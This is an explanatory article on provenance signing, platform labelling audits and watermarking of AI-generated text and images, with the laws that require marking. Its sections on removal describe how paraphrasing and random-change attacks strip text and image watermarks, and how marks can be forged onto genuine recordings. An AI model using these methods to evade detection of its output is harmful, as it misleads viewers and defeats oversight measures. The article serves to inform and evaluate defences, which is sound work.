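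Indicator repeated the audit in 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved. These rates are only a rough guide to what would happen to a signed photograph, because Meta's generator did not appear to attach credentials and the results also depended on which device uploaded the file.

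Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined C2PA's steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026. TikTok had already begun reading credentials in May 2024 to label AI content made elsewhere, according to Fortune (2024). Instagram doesn't label most synthetic images even though Meta is on the committee, so membership is weak evidence that a platform will show credentials.

C2PA's remedy for lost credentials is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository. A viewer can find that copy through an identifier in a hidden watermark or through a fingerprint, a summary computed from the picture that stays similar when the picture is resized. Fingerprints match only approximately, so the coalition recommends that a person review each match. The viewer then has to judge whether the recovered manifest belongs to the picture, a question an intact signature would have settled exactly.

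California amended its AI Transparency Act in October 2025 through Assembly Bill 853. As enacted, the amendment requires large platforms to detect and disclose standard provenance data from 1 January 2027, and forbids them from knowingly stripping it. Manufacturers of cameras, phones and other recording devices must offer users a hidden record of the device and the time. This applies only to devices first produced for sale in the state from 1 January 2028, so the ones people already own aren't covered.

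### When a missing signature means something

Because most real recordings are unsigned, a viewer can learn almost nothing from a missing signature. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 photos are real, 100 are fake, and no fake has a valid signature. Before checking for a signature, a viewer should consider a photo 90% likely to be real. The table shows how likely an unsigned photo is to be real, depending on how many of the real photos reach the viewer with a signature.

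| Real photos that arrive signed | Unsigned real photos | Unsigned fakes | Chance that an unsigned photo is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 855 | 100 | 90% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 82% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 31% |

Even when half of all real photos arrive signed, an unsigned photo is still probably genuine. Signing begins to expose fakes only when nearly every real photo arrives signed, and platforms alone can prevent that by losing signatures. If 95% of real photos started with a signature and platforms lost half of those signatures, an unsigned photo would still have an 83% chance of being genuine.

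Signed photos are useful long before then. A news agency can prove that its picture is the one its photographer took, and a politician will find it harder to dismiss a signed recording as fake. So signing helps honest people convince others before it protects viewers from fakes.

### Witnesses and people who cannot sign

The last row of the table also shows a drawback of signing. When 95% of real photos arrive signed, the 45 real photos without a signature look more suspicious than they do now, through no fault of the people who took them. Some of those people have old phones, and the cheapest iPhone that signs costs $1,199. Others live where the feature is missing. Apple left China out at launch, citing regulatory requirements, and a witness to police violence there may need the feature more than a tourist in California does. C2PA's standard is opt-in, but people can still be disbelieved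 for not signing.

Signing can also expose the person who signs. In the C2PA standard's example, the photo's manifest contains the camera's details and GPS location. Apple objects that C2PA systems can tie a picture to a specific device or person, which is dangerous for photographers working under threat. Companies may also hold identifying records. Nikon had owners request a certificate through its cloud service, which presumably let the company link certificates to accounts.

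C2PA offers signers some privacy. The certificate can identify the camera or software instead of its user, and TikTok's credentials let creators stay anonymous. The standard also lets people redact statements from a manifest, such as a photo's GPS location, as long as the manifest declares that something is missing. But if one device used the same certificate for all its photos, anyone who connected one photo to the owner could connect the others.

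Apple's system avoids that problem by putting the same Apple signature on every finished picture, so outsiders cannot tell whether two came from the same phone. It doesn't record location either. But the photographer has to trust Apple. In comments reported by InfoQ, developers pointed out that the promised anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, though Apple says outside experts can inspect the software that runs there. A reference image also keeps whatever the photographer removes from the ordinary copy, such as a bystander's face, so sharing both versions can expose someone by accident.

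People without a signing device can still use the standard. According to C2PA's paper, somebody can add a credential later in a file's life, and viewers can then trust the file because they trust that signer. A witness could send an unsigned clip to a broadcaster, which would compare it with maps and other footage, remove identifying details and publish it under its own signature. Viewers would rely on the broadcaster's reputation, and the witness would stay anonymous to everyone else. The BBC, CBC and the German broadcaster WDR have already signed some of their content.

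Having a newsroom sign recordings works for events it considers worth checking. But a tenant with a video of a landlord's threats, or a father trying to prove that a voice message from his daughter is real, has nobody to sign the recording.

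## Does watermarking synthetic media last longer than relying on difficulty?

Signing cannot help a tenant whose phone doesn't sign her video. Watermarking requires nothing from her, because it marks synthetic files instead of real ones. The companies that run generators add the watermark, a hidden pattern in the output that software can recognise later.

### A text watermark, step by step

In text, the pattern consists entirely of word choices. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picks one at random, so likelier tokens come up more often. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a way to tilt that choice:

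1. Software puts the previous token through a hash function, which the company can keep secret, and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The random numbers split the vocabulary into a green half and a red half. The split depends on the previous token, so it keeps changing.
3. The software raises the probabilities of the green tokens, and the model picks as usual.
4. To check a text later, someone who knows the hash function recreates the splits and counts the green tokens. This doesn't require the model.

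If we treat each token as a word, a writer who knows nothing about the splits uses green words about half the time. A 200-word text would then have 100 green words on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 (half the square root of 200). A text with 140 green words is 40 above the average, or 5.7 standard deviations. Fewer than one in 100 million texts would have that many green words by chance.

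Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged a text when its green tokens were four standard deviations above the count expected by chance, or about 128 in 200 tokens. The test would wrongly flag about three in 100,000 human-written texts. Watermarked 200-token passages from a small language model averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the test caught 98.4% of them.

Short texts are harder to check. If 70% of the words are green, a text needs 100 words to reach four standard deviations above chance, and a 25-word message reaches only two. The test also misses passages where the model had little choice of words. After "Barack", the next word is almost always "Obama", whatever its colour.

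Google watermarks text from its Gemini chatbot with a related method, SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws several candidate words using the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, with scores determined by a secret key and the last four tokens. In the simplest version, two candidates each score 0 or 1 at random and the higher score wins. If the candidates are different words, the winner scores 1 in 75% of cases, compared with 50% for a word chosen without the key.

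Because the candidates come from the model's probabilities, the tournament never picks a word the model wouldn't have used. Google compared ratings of about 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference in the ratings.

The tournament leaves no trace when both candidates are the same word. If the model gives two words equal chances, the winner scores 1 about 62% of the time. If the model is 95% sure of one word, this falls to 52%, and a checker would need about 28 times as much text to be equally confident. Dathathri and colleagues note that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word. Progress in text generation can therefore weaken a text watermark by leaving fewer choices in which to hide it.

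### Marks in images and video

Google's system for pictures adds the mark after the picture has been generated, so it works with any generator. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes two neural networks that developers train together, an encoder that makes faint changes to a picture and a decoder that checks whether a picture contains them. During training, software applies random edits such as cropping, compression and colour filters to the marked pictures before they reach the decoder. The developers adjust both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes while limiting how visible the changes are.

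The mark can also carry a short message, which might record whose generator made the picture. The version Google offers other companies holds 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image. A stronger mark or a longer message is harder to hide. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

Gowal and colleagues tested that version on 10,000 images with 30 kinds of everyday edit. The decoder recognised 99.98% of the marked images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the unmarked ones. With every edit at its harshest setting, it still recognised 99.72%. The best of the other systems they tested scored 90.62% overall and 83.37% at the harshest settings. Google ran this test on its own product, and the edits imitated ordinary use, not deliberate attempts at removal.

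### Why realism does not weaken a watermark

The 10,000 test images came from ImageNet, a collection of mostly real photographs. A detector that looks for signs of synthesis would have found nothing in them, yet the decoder identified the watermarked ones almost perfectly. The decoder looks for a deliberately added signal, so a more realistic generator doesn't make detection harder. Dathathri and colleagues point out that classifiers that judge text by its style don't have this protection.

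Total variation distance, which limits any detector's accuracy, also implies that watermarking lasts longer than relying on difficulty. The distance between synthetic and real files could fall to zero as generators improve. But a test that catches 99.98% of marked images and flags 0.1% of unmarked ones is possible only if the distance between those two groups is at least 0.998, and the encoder keeps them apart however realistic the images become.

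False alarms are also much rarer. In the earlier example of 1,000 clips with 20 fakes, a detector flagged 98 real clips, and only 16% of its flags were right. A decoder with SynthID's error rates would flag about one real clip. If all 20 fakes carried the mark, about 95% of its flags would be right.

Watermarks can also become outdated. Marked pictures stay in circulation for years, so the decoder has to recognise every version of the mark the company has used. Gowal and colleagues can update the decoder at any time, but they can't repair a weak mark in a picture someone has already downloaded.

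### Generators that add no mark

Anyone can avoid watermarking by making a fake with a generator that adds no mark. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking depends on coordination between the companies that run generators and is hard to enforce on open models. A user who downloads a model's weights can usually skip a watermarking step that comes after generation. Open-weight video models already rank near the top in human ratings, so a forger gives up little quality by using one.

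### Marks lost through editing

Rewriting a text weakens its watermark by replacing the marked word choices with new ones. Suppose a 200-word text has 140 green words, and someone rewrites it so heavily that half the words are green only by chance. The total falls to about 120, or 2.8 standard deviations above chance, which is below the detection threshold.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, had a small language model reword watermarked texts while keeping their meaning. They looked at rewordings of texts whose watermark the detection software had originally recognised. The mark disappeared in every rewording for two methods, including Kirchenbauer's, and in 58 of 59 for an open-source version of SynthID-Text. But the software had recognised only 5 to 9 of the 30 original texts per method, so these results rest on few texts. The low recognition rate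 also suggests a poor setup, since Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of theirs.

Tamim and Khan also cite a larger benchmark called WaterPark, in which SynthID-Text's detection rate fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single rewrite by ChatGPT lowered the detection rate to below 30% for all ten methods tested.

Attempts to remove watermarks from images have had more varied results. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates six removal methods. One succeeded on 2 of 186 images and another on 334 of 500. Detectors trained on each method's output could usually tell that somebody had processed the image, even when the watermark was gone. This evidence probably won't last as long as the watermark, because developers have to train a detector on each new removal method.

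### The impossibility result

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues asked whether any watermark could resist a determined attacker. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably damaging the output. A weak watermark survives only a specified set of changes. They proved that strong watermarking is impossible if the attacker has two abilities:

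- He can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the original request.
- He can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of them can lead to almost any other good output.

The attacker doesn't need the secret key or a model as capable as the one he is attacking. A watermark that rarely flags human work can appear in only a small share of all possible good outputs, so most are unmarked, and the two abilities are enough to reach one. The new output doesn't have to mean the same as the original. A student who wants to pass off a marked essay can use any essay that would get the same grade.

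Zhang and colleagues tried removing three text watermarks. The average detection score, in standard deviations, fell from 6.2 to 1.6 for Kirchenbauer's method, from 8.2 to 1.5 for the second and from 3.5 to 0.7 for the third. In comparisons by GPT-4, the original texts rated only slightly better than the altered ones. They also removed two image watermarks with minor loss of quality.

The theorem applies only if both assumptions hold. Both are well supported for essays, but the second is less certain for a long video, where small changes must keep every frame consistent. The theorem also doesn't cover the cost of an attack, so removal could be possible but too expensive for bulk fraud. Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve. If so, better AI will make watermarks easier to remove, though it won't make intact ones harder to read. Zhang and colleagues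 still see uses for weak watermarks, such as making misinformation more expensive to produce.

### Marks on genuine material

Someone could also forge a watermark on a genuine picture to discredit it, which Gowal and colleagues list among the threats to their system. A politician caught on a real recording could point to a forged mark as evidence that the recording is fake, which would be more convincing than a bare denial. To make forgery harder, Gowal and colleagues tie each mark to the content of its picture, so that copying it to another picture shouldn't work. A company can also require a match with its own record of generated pictures before it confirms a mark.

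Genuine work often picks up a watermark without any intent to deceive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that a press officer who uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to tidy or translate a press release could give it an AI signature. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), light proofreading involves too few of Claude's own choices for the watermark to register, but a translation is watermarked throughout because Claude chooses every word. The watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

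Rare errors also add up. At Kirchenbauer's threshold, a check of a million essays that students wrote themselves would wrongly flag about 30.

### Who can read a mark

Companies have reasons to restrict the software that reads their watermarks, because people who want to remove or forge marks could use it to test their attempts. Google's reader was open only to trusted testers in October 2025, but the next month Google began letting Gemini app users check images for its mark. Anthropic's reader is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, and for some businesses, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Each reader normally recognises only its own company's key, so a recipient who doesn't know which generator to suspect has to try several.

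Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a company is watermarking its output at all. In September 2026, Desyatirikov tried to detect Claude's watermark without the key, using a published test for word preferences that change with the preceding text (*Watermark Claims Under Test*, 2026). The test found nothing in ten setups, although Anthropic states that the model has a watermark.

A redesigned test found a shift of 0.57 in that model, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 in two Claude models that Anthropic then listed as unmarked. Desyatirikov still called the result inconclusive because the model had refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often in some contexts than in others. An open model without a watermark showed a similarly large shift. But after Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them showed a shift as large as the first model's, with the same pattern and no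 refusals. A real watermark is therefore the most likely explanation.

### What the law requires

Three large jurisdictions now require companies to mark synthetic content.

| Law | In force from | Content | Hidden mark | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Text, images, audio, video | A machine-readable mark | Under the code of practice, eligible organisations |
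| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Metadata naming the provider, with watermarks encouraged | Platforms, which must look for the metadata |
| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | The provider, the system and the time | Anyone, with a free tool from the provider |

In the EU, companies must also visibly label any deepfakes they publish and any AI-written text they publish on matters of public interest (SCL's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026)). Generators already on the market in August had a transition period that apparently ended on 2 December 2026, when, according to BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, the marking duties began to apply.

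A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* dates the final version to 10 June 2026, and Anthropic counts around 190 signatories. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, about 150 words, for text. Most scam texts are shorter than that, as is a daughter's message asking for money.

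China also requires visible labels and forbids people to maliciously remove or forge the marks. Its platforms must label a post as suspected synthetic content if they find traces of generation but no metadata. California's law covers only generators with more than a million monthly users, and it requires the hidden mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. The removal rates for images suggest that watermarks may not meet that standard. Tamim and Khan's results don't bear on it, because they tested text, which the law's hidden-mark requirement doesn't cover.

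The EU's duty to mark synthetic media covers open-source systems, but it is more effective against the developer who releases a model than against a criminal who downloads it and turns off the marking.

Evidence of compliance comes mostly from the companies themselves. By early December 2026, Anthropic listed text watermarks for all 19 Claude models in its table, back to Claude Opus 3, though the mark may be unreliable in six older models when developers change certain settings. Desyatirikov's audit gives this some outside support. Viewers benefit only if a platform reads the mark and shows a label, and in Indicator's 2026 audit Instagram labelled 14% of synthetic test posts.

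### What a missing mark shows

A watermark is informative only when a reader finds it. Anthropic warns that text without a detectable watermark may still have come from Claude, because the text may be too short or too heavily edited, or the model may not have had a watermark at the time.

Suppose that 1,000 clips include 900 real ones, 80 synthetic ones that ordinary users made with generators that add a watermark, and 20 forgeries made with a generator that doesn't. If a platform removes every watermarked clip, 920 remain, including all 20 forgeries, whose share rises from 2% to about 2.2%. Watermarking has removed most of the synthetic clips but none of those meant to deceive, so viewers who assume that unmarked clips are real are no safer than before.

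A missing signature becomes suspicious once nearly all honest photographers sign, but a missing watermark would become reassuring only if forgers also marked their fakes, which they have good reason not to do. Watermarking does burden honest people much less, since a witness with an old phone doesn't come under suspicion when her video has no mark.
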